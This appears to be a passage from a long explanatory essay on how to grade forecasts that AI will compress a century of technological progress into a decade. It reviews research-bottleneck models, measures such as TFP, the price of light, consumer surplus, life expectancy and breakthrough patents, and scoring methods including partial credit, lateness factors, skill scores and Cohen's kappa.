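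The same boom counts as less than half a century of progress or more than a full century, depending on the baseline. The economists whose forecasts are used in the last two rows had already allowed for some effect from AI, so a ratio based on those forecasts measures how much AI surprised them. Measuring the speed-up itself requires a forecast that leaves AI out.

When a claim names its baseline, the grader should use it. For MacAskill and Moorhouse, that is the pace of the last century. Amodei's baseline is the work of unaided human biologists, which could be easier to match. The number of researchers can't grow by 4 percent a year forever when world population is growing by about 1 percent and slowing. If research effort also grew by only 1 percent a year, the model's normal rate would eventually settle at about 0.3 percent, and a century at that rate would raise TFP by 37 percent. Someone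 who expects little from unaided science should therefore find "a century in a decade" easier to believe, because the decade would need less progress to match the century.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

The model covers only the thinking part of research, which also needs laboratories, materials and time for cells to grow. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, argues that the bottlenecks in biomedical science are "physical, institutional, and human", citing grants that take 12 to 18 months to fund. Oettl (2026), in *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth*, makes a related distinction between industries. An AI can write and test software thousands of times without touching the physical world, but drugs and chips have to be physically made and tested.

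MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this will slow things down but doubt that it will be enough to prevent a century in a decade. They argue that AI research labour would be so abundant that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of it to designing the most informative experiments and analysing the results. Simulations and old data could replace some experiments, while people, and later robots, could run many more of the rest. They also expect AI researchers to have advantages no human has, such as expertise in many fields at once.

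The paper also estimates the drag, using a revised equation in which research effort is C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical labour and equipment. The 0.7 comes from labour's share of research spending. If P doesn't grow at all, the initial jump in C has to be about 80-fold instead of 21.5-fold, and C then has to grow by 57 percent a year instead of 40. Together these multiply C by about 7,400, which the paper rounds up to 10,000. The increase in its conservative scenario is a thousand times larger than that.

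That answer depends on the form of the equation. When the two inputs are multiplied together, enough thinking can make up for any shortage of experiments, so a trillion brilliant biologists sharing one test tube would still make rapid progress. Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) instead models research as many tasks, all of them necessary, so the slow ones hold back the total. Its main examples combine the tasks with a harmonic mean, the average used for speeds over equal distances. A car that covers half the distance at 30 miles an hour can't average more than 60, however fast it covers the other half.

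About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. Jones calculates that research would speed up only 2.25 times if machines became infinitely good at everything that third now pays for. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that human researchers do now, even if it did them infinitely well. If it took over 80 percent of them, machines would need to be only about ten times as productive as today to reach the same speed-up. Jones concludes that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would not produce a tenfold speed-up if more than half of human research tasks cannot be done on a computer.

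The evidence for such strong bottlenecks is indirect. In a 2019 study, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technological fields. In the median field, the combination was close to a harmonic mean, but the study compared people, and AI may combine with laboratories differently. Amodei thinks ingenuity has been the scarcer input in biology, because a few researchers make the major discoveries, often repeatedly, and many successful projects began as poorly funded afterthoughts. He also argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work, and points out that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

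MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to conceding the point in a note. Each extra researcher may add less and less because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. They try an equation in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, and leave out fishing out. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth from 1.5 percent a year to 19.6 percent, a speed-up of 13, and they write that "the case no longer seems clear" once fishing out is added back. The case looks weaker still over the full decade, because effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end. If effort rises at a steady rate, growth averages about 10.6 percent a year, a speed-up of 7.

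### When only some fields speed up

Everyone in this dispute expects mathematics and software to progress much faster than drug development and particle physics. AI has already solved many open problems in mathematics, so a grader needs a rule for whether gains in one field are enough to fulfill the whole prediction.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the average across fields. Suppose there are ten equally important fields, and nine advance at their normal speed while one advances 91 times as fast. The plain average is (9 + 91) / 10 = 10, so the decade counts as a century of progress even though nine of the ten fields did not speed up. The harmonic mean of the same ten numbers is about 1.1.

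The plain average suits a claim about how much people discover much better than a claim about the economy, because most products depend on many kinds of work, including slow parts that Jones and Tonetti call "weak links". Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, and they calculate that infinite productivity at everything software now does would raise GDP by about 2 percent. Infinite productivity across cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise it by less than 20 percent, which is eight or nine years of ordinary growth. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem in a note saying that average progress across fields does not translate directly into TFP, because an industry that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

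AI research has a similar problem. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), tasks in which AI improves slowly take up a growing share of research costs and "eventually govern aggregate progress".

Weak links may not prevent fast growth permanently, since AI may automate them too. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks the vast majority would have to be automated before growth accelerated much. In the simulations by Jones and Tonetti, growth in income per person reaches only about 2.5 percent in 2075 if automation continues as before. If the whole economy starts to improve like the computer industry, growth reaches nearly 10 percent by 2040 and keeps accelerating unless some essential tasks always need people. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the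 two groups to this issue. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, disputes the simulations and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040 because automation will come sooner. A century of income growth in a decade requires 22 percent a year. Bayesian Investor's forecast for 2040 exceeds that rate, while even the faster simulation reaches less than half of it by then.

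## Choosing measures of large-scale change

Income growth is only one way to check for a century of progress, and a grader who picks another measure may reach a different verdict. An ideal measure would respond within a few years, separate the effect of one technology from everything else that changed at the same time, and leave advocates and sceptics little room to choose a version that favours their side. No existing measure does all of this, so a grader needs several with different weaknesses.

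### Output and productivity

Economists usually start with output per hour of work and TFP. The economist Robert Gordon, writing for the IMF (2016), calls TFP "the best proxy available" for the effect of innovation on growth. His figures for the United States, with the rates of output per hour before 1920 and after 1970 as Knowledge at Wharton reports them, are:

| Period | Growth in output per hour (percent a year) | TFP growth (percent a year) |
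|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 1.5 | not given |
| 1920–1970 | 2.82 | 1.89 |
| 1970–2014 | 1.62 | 0.64 |

At 1.89 percent a year, TFP multiplied by about 2.5 in 50 years, but it rose by only about a third in the next 44. According to Gordon, this is because the inventions made after 1970 changed a narrower part of life. By the table's figures, the speed-up ratio of 10 implied by "a century in a decade" would also be unusual, since TFP grew only three times as fast in Gordon's best half-century as in the slow period that followed.

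The choice of dates affects the result. Gordon (2018) splits the years after 1970 at 2006, which puts the financial crisis and the weak recovery in a separate period. A grader could attribute that period's slow growth to disappointing inventions or to the crisis.

Productivity also responds late. Factories took decades to see large productivity gains from electric motors, and statistical agencies keep revising recent figures. In early 2026 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued that AI was already raising US productivity, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity*. He cited a cut of about 403,000 in the official estimate of job growth, while output grew at a 3.7 percent rate in the fourth quarter. But The Decoder noted that the growth could have come from building data centers. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, first concluded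 that gains in individual workplaces were not showing up in the national figures, but changed that view in March 2026 after a large upward revision.

### Prices adjusted for quality

To measure real output, statisticians have to remove inflation, and they can mistake an improvement in a product for a rise in its price. The economist William Nordhaus tested how large this error could be by measuring the price of light. The BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters* describes how he burned 20 pounds of wood, and later sesame oil in a Roman lamp, and recorded the brightness with a light meter. He could then express the light from any technology in lumen-hours (a candle gives off about 13 lumens) and calculate how long someone had to work to pay for a fixed amount.

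Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now* lists his results for 1,000 lumen-hours, which a modern bulb produces in just under an hour:

| Date | Hours of work |
|---|---|
| Paleolithic | 58 |
| 1800 | 5.4 |
| 1900 | 0.22 |
| 1992 | 0.00012 |

Nordhaus's *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* compares the true price of light with the price that conventional methods would have recorded. Conventional methods would have overstated the price by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since the start of the industrial age. Over two centuries, that is an error of 3.5 to 4 percent a year, which is larger than most countries' growth rates.

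Nordhaus chose light because it had changed so much. If every product had improved like light, the official history of living standards would be badly wrong. *The Price of Nails since 1700* finds that nails became roughly ten times cheaper relative to other goods between the late 1700s and the mid-20th century, a large fall but much smaller than the one for light. Because products differ so much, both advocates and sceptics of a claim of large change can always find one that supports their case, such as light for advocates or haircuts for sceptics.

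A product's price is also a poor measure of change in the whole economy unless the grader knows how much people spend on the product. Equitable Growth's *Understanding Economic Growth* (2014) cites an estimate that spending on light has been 0.72 percent of world GDP for 300 years. If the price of a product with that share falls by 3.5 percent a year, the decline adds about 0.025 percentage points to annual growth. By the same arithmetic, improvements in lighting since Babylon have made people about 9 percent richer. (The article prints 90 percent, but its inputs give 9.) This estimate counts only the savings on light, so it leaves out night shifts, evening classes and other things cheap light made possible.

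### What free goods are worth to their users

GDP has a different problem with free products. *GDP-B*, a talk by Brynjolfsson (2025), gives photography as an example. People took 80 billion photos in 2000 and 1.6 trillion in 2021, while the price of each fell from about 50 cents to zero. Because film and cameras largely disappeared from the shops, GDP fell as people took more pictures.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors try to measure *consumer surplus*, the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, by offering people money to give the product up. In their study of AI chatbots, *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked each user whether they would go without such tools for a month in exchange for one randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. The share who refused at each price gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average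 value, which was $124.50 a month in March 2026. Multiplying by 115 million US users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year.

Their estimates of the surplus have risen quickly. *AI’s Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (Collis and Brynjolfsson, 2025) put it at $97 billion for 2024. The later surveys put it at $116 billion in July 2025 and, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, $183 billion in July 2026. The $67 billion increase over that year is about 0.2 percent of US GDP, or roughly a tenth of a normal year's growth in income per person.

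But half of the users in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month. If everyone valued it at that amount, the annual total would be $16 billion, so an advocate can cite the mean and a sceptic the median. The median also varies widely between surveys. The team found a median of 52 cents for AI tools in a small survey in December 2024, and $3.39 in July 2025. In preliminary results from other surveys between those dates, the median for ChatGPT alone was $25, about the same as for bananas.

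Larger sums are harder to believe. MIT Sloan reported a median value of $17,530 a year for search engines. Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018) found that figure implausible. In Brynjolfsson's 2025 results, all 24 categories of digital goods together came to about $900 a month, or $10,800 a year. The two estimates can't both be right unless search engines lost much of their value in between.

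Offering people money to give up a product is a better measure of how much they value it when the offer is real. In one Facebook experiment, about 400 people deactivated their accounts for money. But demanding a large payment doesn't show that the product is good for them, since a smoker might also demand a lot to give up cigarettes. Brynjolfsson cites a study that attributes 31 percent of social media use to a lack of self-control.

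Nobody surveyed people in 1900 about giving up electric light, so the method has no 150-year record. Brynjolfsson's team has tried asking a language model to answer as people in the past would have. The model's median values for Facebook matched those of real respondents from 2016 to 2024, but that is a poor test of whether it could estimate how a household in 1900 would have answered.

### Life expectancy and health

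US life expectancy rose from 45 to 72 between 1870 and 1970, according to the description of Gordon's book in *Tech Slowdown Threatens the American Dream* (2016). It rose by only about seven years over the next half-century or so. Like TFP, life expectancy makes the period before 1970 look far more revolutionary than the period after.

Life expectancy at birth is how long a newborn would live, on average, if this year's death rates at every age never changed. It is not a forecast of how long anyone will live, so a pandemic affects it immediately, while laboratory research affects it slowly. US life expectancy fell by more than two years between 2019 and 2021, then recovered to about 79 by 2024. A grader who measured from 2021 would find it rising at more than three times the historical pace of almost three months a year, even though no medical revolution caused the increase.

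Life expectancy also responds weakly to some enormous achievements. Eliminating cancer would add only about three years to US life expectancy, because most of the people saved are old and would die of something else fairly soon. The cancer death rate is a much better measure for Amodei's prediction about cancer, but it reflects earlier detection and the decline of smoking as well as new treatments. A randomized trial can isolate one drug's effect, but nobody can run a trial that withholds AI from half the world.

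### Adoption curves

An adoption curve shows the share of people or households using a technology over time. It responds faster than any other measure here, and enthusiasts often quote it. *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (Fruits and Stout, 2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of US adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024, and that it had spread faster than personal computers or the internet had at a comparable stage. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use another series, which gives 46 percent for about the same time and 56 percent a year later.

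Fast adoption partly reflects low cost. A household that wanted electricity in 1910 needed wiring and a power line, while someone who wants a chatbot today can open a free account on a phone they already own. Fast adoption also doesn't show that a technology matters much to the economy. The share of US homes with a television rose from about 9 percent in 1950 to 87 percent in 1960, but few people credit television with that decade's productivity growth.

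Estimates of AI use depend heavily on how a user is defined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that 15 percent of the AI users in their sample used it rarely and 44 percent frequently. They also cite estimates that AI supports between 1 and 7 percent of working hours. Depending on the measure, one could truthfully report that most adults use AI or that AI has no part in more than 90 percent of working hours.

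### Breakthrough patents

A simple count of patents gives a minor improvement to a lamp cover the same weight as the telephone. Counting how often later patents cite each one is little better for the 19th century, because US patents did not list citations consistently until 1947. *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) instead compares the text of more than nine million US patents from 1840 to 2010.

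Their method looks for patents that differ from what came before and resemble what came after:

1. Give each word in a patent more weight if earlier patents rarely used it. "Alternating current" counts heavily in Nikola Tesla's motor patent of 1888 because the phrase was new.
2. Score the similarity of each pair of patents from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (the same words in the same proportions).
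3. Divide a patent's total similarity to those of the next ten years by its total similarity to those of the previous five.
4. Subtract the average for the year, to allow for changes in language, and call the top 10 percent of all patents breakthroughs.

Breakthroughs per person came in three waves, from 1870 to 1880, from 1920 to 1935, and from 1985 to the end of the data. As a check, the team looked up about 250 historically famous patents. On average, these ranked above 74 percent of all patents, compared with 54 percent when ranked by citations. However, the patents for pasteurization and Morse code ranked in the bottom fifth.

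The most recent wave is hard to reconcile with Gordon's figures. According to Poets&Quants' *Breakthrough Innovations Are Alive and Well* (2019), the patent researchers agree with him that productivity growth has slowed, but think current innovation is comparable to the earlier booms. Both could be right, because patents record inventions, while productivity measures how much the economy gained from them. Kelly and colleagues also acknowledge that the rise of software patents may have inflated the most recent wave.

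The method would work badly for AI. No one can score a patent until ten years of later patents exist, so the scores for a full decade would not be complete until ten years after it ended. Subtracting the yearly average would also remove any improvement that AI made to all inventions equally. If AI systems write the patents, similar wording may come from the software rather than from one invention influencing another.

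### Research productivity

The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, whose estimates underlie the 600-fold figure, measure research productivity, or the progress each researcher produces. They divide the growth rate of some result, such as crop yields or the number of transistors on a chip, by the effective number of researchers, which they calculate by dividing research spending by the typical wage of a skilled worker. If research productivity keeps halving every 13 years, it will fall by 41 percent in a decade, so even constant productivity would be a remarkable change.

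Estimates of research productivity depend heavily on how output is measured. Transistor counts have grown by a roughly constant percentage a year while the number of researchers has kept rising, which looks like declining productivity. If output is instead measured by the number of transistors added each year, researchers have become vastly more productive.

AI also makes research inputs hard to count. If a laboratory replaces half of its 1,000 researchers with AI and its technology keeps improving at the same rate, progress per human researcher doubles. But if the lab spends more on chips than it saves on wages, progress per dollar falls. Neither figure is enough to tell whether a century of progress has occurred, because enough effort could produce it even at very low productivity.

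### Asking people to rank inventions

When Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries, the 93 physicists in their survey favoured work from the 1910s to the 1930s. A panel like this can consider things that barely show up in economic data, but its judgments also reflect its members' tastes and the usual bias towards older discoveries.

The way a comparison is framed can also determine its result. In 2012 Gordon asked readers to choose between keeping running water, indoor toilets and the electronics of 2002, and having everything invented since then but no plumbing. He expected nearly everyone to keep the plumbing. But this compares all the benefits of plumbing with only ten years of improvements in electronics. A fairer question would compare a decade of improvements in each.

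Here is how the measures compare:

| Measure | How soon it responds | Room to pick a flattering version | Does it isolate one technology? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour and TFP | Years to decades | Some, through the choice of dates | No |
| Quality-adjusted prices | Months | A lot, through the choice of product | Yes, but only for direct savings |
| Consumer surplus | Months | A lot, through averages and wording | Yes, but only for users |
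| Life expectancy | Immediately for deaths, decades for research | Little, except for the start year | No |
| Adoption | Months | A lot, through the definition of a user | Yes, but it measures use, not benefit |
| Breakthrough patents | Ten years or more | Little once the method is fixed | Only by field |
| Research productivity | Years | A lot, through the choice of result and inputs | No |
| Expert panels | Months, with a bias towards older inventions | Some, through the choice of panel and question | Only as opinion |

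### Giving one technology the credit

A measure may rise after AI arrives for other reasons, so the grader also needs an estimate of what would have happened without AI. Economic historians have made such estimates for older technologies. In 1964, Robert Fogel estimated what the United States would have lost in 1890 if it had moved its farm goods by canal and wagon instead of by rail. The loss came to a few percent of national output, far less than the railways' reputation suggested, because the alternatives were better than people assumed.

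The same reasoning applies to inventions that would have come later anyway. If AI finds a drug in 2031 that human researchers would have found in 2040, AI deserves credit for nine years of the drug's benefits. A grader who also credits it with the benefits after 2040 will overstate its effect.

Surveys are another way to separate the effects of different technologies. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, estimate that Facebook added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to welfare growth, and that better smartphones added about 0.63. But people use Facebook on smartphones, so the two estimates overlap. If a service needs both a phone and a network, losing either one removes all of the service's value, and a careless grader could count that value twice.

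Comparisons between firms or regions that adopt a technology at different times can also help, if the early adopters were not already growing faster. These comparisons miss any benefit that spreads to everyone at once, such as that of a new scientific theory.

A grader should ask separately whether a century of progress happened and whether AI caused it. The measures alone are enough to answer the first question. For the second, the grader should at least subtract the output that consists of building AI. Otherwise, if companies used the prediction to raise money for data centers, the resulting construction boom would count as evidence for the prediction.

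### The 1990s measured twice

Human Progress gives the efficiency of an ordinary light bulb in 1990 as about 14 lumens per watt and that of a compact fluorescent bulb in 1992 as about 68, a 4.8-fold improvement. AIER quotes Nordhaus's finding that lighting efficiency improved by an average of 3.5 percent a year between 1800 and 1992. At that pace, a 4.8-fold gain takes about 46 years. The 1990s would therefore have had a speed-up ratio of 4.6 even if lighting had not improved at all in the rest of the decade.

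US output per hour grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1990s, close to its average since 1890. By this measure, the decade produced roughly ten years' worth of progress at the average rate, so the ratio of progress to elapsed time was about 1.

Both calculations are correct, but one describes the best lamp on sale and the other describes the whole economy. Compact fluorescent bulbs had been available since the early 1980s, yet most American homes still used ordinary bulbs when the decade ended. Altman's claim that the cost of using AI falls tenfold every year is also about the best product available. It could be correct even in a decade when the economy grew at its usual rate.

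### A basket for "a century in a decade"

A grader can limit this problem by choosing several measures and fixing the rule for combining them before the decade begins. The measures below are for MacAskill and Moorhouse's version of the claim, which covers technology in general. The decade begins at their trigger point, when AI has automated half of machine learning research.

| Measure | A century at the past pace, and so the threshold |
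|---|---|
| US TFP | 3.5 times its starting level |
| What an hour's work buys, for the median of 50 consumer products drawn at random and adjusted for quality | 7 times as much |
| Women's life expectancy in the country where it is highest | 24 more years |
| New products that spread from under 5 percent of US homes to over half | 10 |
| New technologies that a panel of historians rates at least as important as the median entry on MacAskill and Moorhouse's list | 14 |

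The first two thresholds equal a century of growth at 1.25 and 2 percent a year. The life expectancy figure assumes that the long-term gain of almost three months a year continues. The threshold of ten products matches the number that have spread in the same way since about 1925: refrigerators, televisions, clothes dryers, air conditioning, microwave ovens, dishwashers, video players, computers, mobile phones and internet connections. MacAskill and Moorhouse list 28 technologies, so the top half contains 14. The historians rank those 28 before the decade begins so that they cannot adjust the standard later.

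Drawing the consumer products at random prevents anyone from cherry-picking products like light. The basket excludes consumer surplus because there isn't a century of past data on it, and breakthrough patents because the results would come too late. It also excludes research productivity, which measures how hard it was to make progress, because the claim is about how much progress was made.

For mixed results, convert each measure into years' worth of progress and take the median. If the median is at least 100, the claim is true. Between 20 and 100, it is false but technology sped up considerably. Below 20, there was no large acceleration. Here is an invented decade:

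| Measure | Result | Years' worth |
|---|---|---|
| TFP | Grows 4 percent a year | 32 |
| What an hour's work buys | 3 times as much | 55 |
| Life expectancy | 8 more years | 33 |
| Products in most homes | 6 | 60 |
| Historians' panel | 20 technologies | 143 |

The median is 55 years, so the claim is false, although progress was more than five times as fast as usual. Either side could have picked a single measure to suit its case, such as the historians' count for an advocate or TFP for a sceptic. The median also prevents one extreme result from determining the verdict. If the historians had counted 80 new technologies, the average of the five measures would have risen to 150 years, while the median would have stayed at 55.

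The grader should use the figures available two years after the decade ends and ignore later revisions. If an agency stops publishing one of the series, the grader uses the median of the remaining four results.

This basket of measures favours progress that reaches people. A decade of brilliant discoveries that had not yet left the laboratory would score well with the panel of historians and badly on every other measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse might reasonably object, since they count technological progress rather than its benefits. A grader who agrees with them can use the panel alone, but has to say so at the start.

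### What the speaker meant

A more general objection is that no basket captures what people mean by a century of progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse's own history of the last hundred years includes the atomic bomb and decolonisation, which these measures would largely miss. Someone who calls AI a civilizational change may be thinking of power, work or what it is like to grow up, none of which the basket covers.

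The objection is partly correct. If the median comes out at 55, the grader has refuted only the version of the claim that the basket describes, and should print the original words beside the verdict. But the forecaster said "a century", which is a quantity, and presumably expected a measurable difference between a century of progress and an ordinary decade. If technology had advanced by a hundred years and most of these measures had barely moved, the forecaster would need to explain why the measures didn't reflect that progress.

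The grader and the forecaster should ideally agree on the measures before the decade begins. The grader can send the forecaster the proposed basket and ask which measures to replace. A forecaster who would rather count weapons or forms of government can propose a way to do so. One who rejects every measure gives investors and legislators no way to check the prediction.

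## Writing the grading rules

A basket of measures lists what the grader will look up when the decade ends. The grader also needs rules for turning the results into grades, because many large predictions come true only partly or late.

### Five grades instead of one verdict

A claim that a technology will remake civilization usually contains several predictions: someone will build it, people will use it, some statistic will change, and daily life will change. A five-part scorecard has a separate grade for each of these and a fifth for timing.

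| Grade | Question |
|---|---|
| Capability | Does the thing exist as described? |
| Adoption | Is it in wide use? |
| Measured effect | Did the chosen metrics move as predicted? |
| Social consequence | Did the promised change in people's lives follow? |
| Timing | How late or slow was it? |

The grader gives timing a number where possible and grades everything else "yes", "partly" or "no". Unless the speaker gave a different figure, "wide use" can mean half of the households or firms the claim is about. The grader leaves a line blank if the speaker said nothing on the subject, so an engineer who predicted only that a machine would work does not get a "no" for wide use if few people buy it.

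Suppose someone had said at the start of 2018 that by the end of 2025 driverless taxis would serve most large US cities, halve road deaths and free families from owning a car. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026), in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, counts five major cities where the company Waymo ran such taxis in 2025, with remote staff who step in when a car gets stuck. The claim would score like this:

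| Grade | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Partly | The taxis run with nobody at the wheel, but need remote help |
| Adoption | No | Five major cities |
| Measured effect | No | US road deaths stayed close to their 2018 level |
| Social consequence | No | Most families still own a car |
| Timing | Late | Nearly a year overdue in December 2026 |

A single verdict of "false" would be accurate, but the claim would have received the same verdict if nobody had ever built a driverless car. An average of the grades has a similar fault, because a technology that everyone uses to no measurable effect can get the same average as one that transforms the lives of a few users.

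Separate grades also make sense because the stages move at different speeds. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, distinguishes the speeds of new research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the world's economy. He thinks many people go wrong by assuming these speeds are the same.

### Partial credit

The authors of the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, end each issue with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grade them a year later. Of the 69 they have graded since 2018, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Their success rate depends on what a partial is worth:

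| Credit for a partial | All 69 predictions | The ten made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 percent | 20 percent |
| Half | 57 percent | 45 percent |
| Full | 67 percent | 70 percent |

Half of the 2025 predictions were partly correct, so the year scores much worse than average if those predictions get no credit and slightly better than average if they get full credit. A grader therefore has to set the rule before counting, and should publish the totals for correct, partly correct and wrong predictions so that readers can apply a different rule.

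The State of AI Report gives a partial when a prediction had the right direction but failed a specific condition, such as the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong company. For example, it gave a partial to its prediction that opposition to data centers would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 US election results, because only the first part had come true. Splitting the prediction in two would produce one hit and one miss, which earns the same score as half credit but shows readers which half failed. Splitting is too generous when one half was never in doubt, so each part should be something a reasonable person could have bet against at the time.

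For a prediction about a quantity, "partly" can mean that the quantity moved at least half of the predicted distance by the deadline.

### Late or slow

In 2018 the State of AI report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. The report marked this prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. The *lateness factor* is the time an event took divided by the time predicted. This event took four years instead of one, so its lateness factor is 4. State of AI says its misses have more to do with timing than direction, a distinction that a plain count of hits and misses would hide.

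The factor, which is the actual time divided by the predicted time, exaggerates small delays when the deadline was short. In *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, the leading AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached it in October, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). This took six months instead of two, which gives a factor of 3 for a delay of only four months. The grader should report the delay in months alongside the factor.

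If a predicted event has not happened yet, graders can still calculate a minimum for the factor, which is the actual wait divided by the predicted wait. If someone predicted at the end of 2016 that something would exist in five years, and it still doesn't exist at the end of 2026, the factor is at least 2. Graders who leave such cases out of an average understate how late the predicted events are.

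For quantities that rise gradually, a more useful measure is the *pace multiplier*, which is the progress made over a period divided by the progress predicted for it. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5 percent, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, so the pace multiplier is 0.19. Dividing 74.5 by 85 would give 0.88, but most of that credit would be for progress made before the prediction.

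Combining several multipliers also requires choosing whether to average over categories or over individual predictions. AI Futures Project gets 58 to 66 percent for the whole scenario when it averages over categories, but 75 or 84 percent when it averages over individual predictions. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power.

If the pace stays constant, a multiplier of 0.5 corresponds to a lateness factor of 2. Neither number replaces a true-or-false grade when somebody had to act by the deadline. If a city cancels a bus line because driverless taxis are due in five years, and they take ten, knowing the lateness factor does little to help the city.

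### Claims that carry no probability

Kent's and Wark's figures help with a single word such as "likely". Many claims have no such word, or surround the prediction with a page of qualifications. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, developed a way to score them:

1. Copy every predicted event out of the document, keeping the wording close to the original.
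2. Ask several readers what probability the document gives each event, regardless of what they believe themselves, and average their answers.
3. Ask other people, who have not seen the document, whether each event happened.
4. Score the averaged probabilities as if the author had stated them.

The team tried this on 14 political forecasts, including two declassified US National Intelligence Estimates. Together, the 14 forecasts contained 237 predicted events. Readers agreed fairly well on the probabilities, with a correlation of 0.70, where 1 would mean identical answers. The outcome raters could determine whether 187 of the events had happened. Of the 51 events to which readers had assigned a probability of about 90 percent, 41 (80 percent) happened.

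Some claims were too vague even for this method. Three readers gave 70, 30 and 50 percent to the prediction that Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Two raters then disagreed about whether Turkey had done so, so the prediction got no score. A grader should report how many claims go unscored, since that is a useful result in itself.

An author's choice of what to publish also affects the score. Most forecasts in these documents had inferred probabilities between 70 and 90 percent, because analysts rarely include obvious predictions or events they don't expect. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who published only 75 percent predictions would have an average Brier score of about 0.19 (lower is better), while one who also included a hundred certainties would score much better. Lehner and colleagues therefore trust calibration more than average error when judging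 published documents.

### Allowing for difficulty

To allow for difficulty, a grader can compare the forecaster with a naive forecast, such as "the trend will continue" or "nothing unusual will happen". With probabilities, the comparison is a *skill score*:

> skill = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score / naive forecast's Brier score)

A perfect forecaster has a skill of 1, and one who only matches the naive forecast has a skill of 0. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had language models forecast 1,499 events, 29 percent of which happened. About 30 percent of yes-or-no questions on the forecasting website Metaculus have historically ended in yes, and a naive forecast of 30 percent for every event would have scored 0.207. The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, scored 0.134, so its skill was 1 − 0.134/0.207,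 or 0.35.

When predictions come without probabilities, the grader can compare the hit rate with how often such events happen. The State of AI Report says that most of its predictions concern unlikely events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. A hit rate of 48 percent is impressive if comparable events happen a fifth of the time, but no better than luck if they happen half the time. The State of AI Report doesn't say how often comparable events happen, so someone would have to estimate that for each prediction.

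A competing forecast from the same period is often a better comparison than a naive rule, because it was made under the same uncertainty. *AI 2027* overestimated progress on SWE-bench, but so did the respondents to a forecasting survey, who expected a score of 88 percent by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81 percent.

Rival forecasters have to answer the same questions. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, took 99 predictions from 41 intelligence reports, posted them on a prediction market inside the US intelligence community, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, disputed that conclusion because the analysts who inferred the reports' probabilities had first written down their own forecasts on the same questions, which may have influenced how they read the reports. Using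 readers who have not made their own forecasts would be safer.

### Blind graders and hindsight

The grader should write the criteria before looking up any outcomes. If the outcomes are already common knowledge, someone else can write the criteria from the original text alone. The grader can also state what would change a provisional verdict, as *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does for an essay that predicted AGI by 2027. That scorecard lists two predictions as open and two as too early to grade.

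At least two people should grade each claim independently. In the study by Lehner and colleagues, when both raters gave a verdict, they agreed 79 percent of the time. If the raters were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each was right about 88 percent of the time (0.88² + 0.12² = 0.79).

Raw agreement can mislead when most predictions fail. Two graders who each mark 95 percent of claims false at random will agree on about 90 percent of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

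> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The raters in Lehner's study judged about 61 percent of the settled events true. Two raters who judged events true at random at that rate would agree about 53 percent of the time, so 79 percent agreement gives a kappa of roughly 0.56. That is high enough to show that the criteria have some meaning, but about one verdict in five would still depend on the rater.

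Graders who know the outcome may also misremember what people expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this using President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before each trip, students in Israel estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. After the trip, the researchers unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their answers, or reconstruct them if they had forgotten, and then to say which events they thought had happened.

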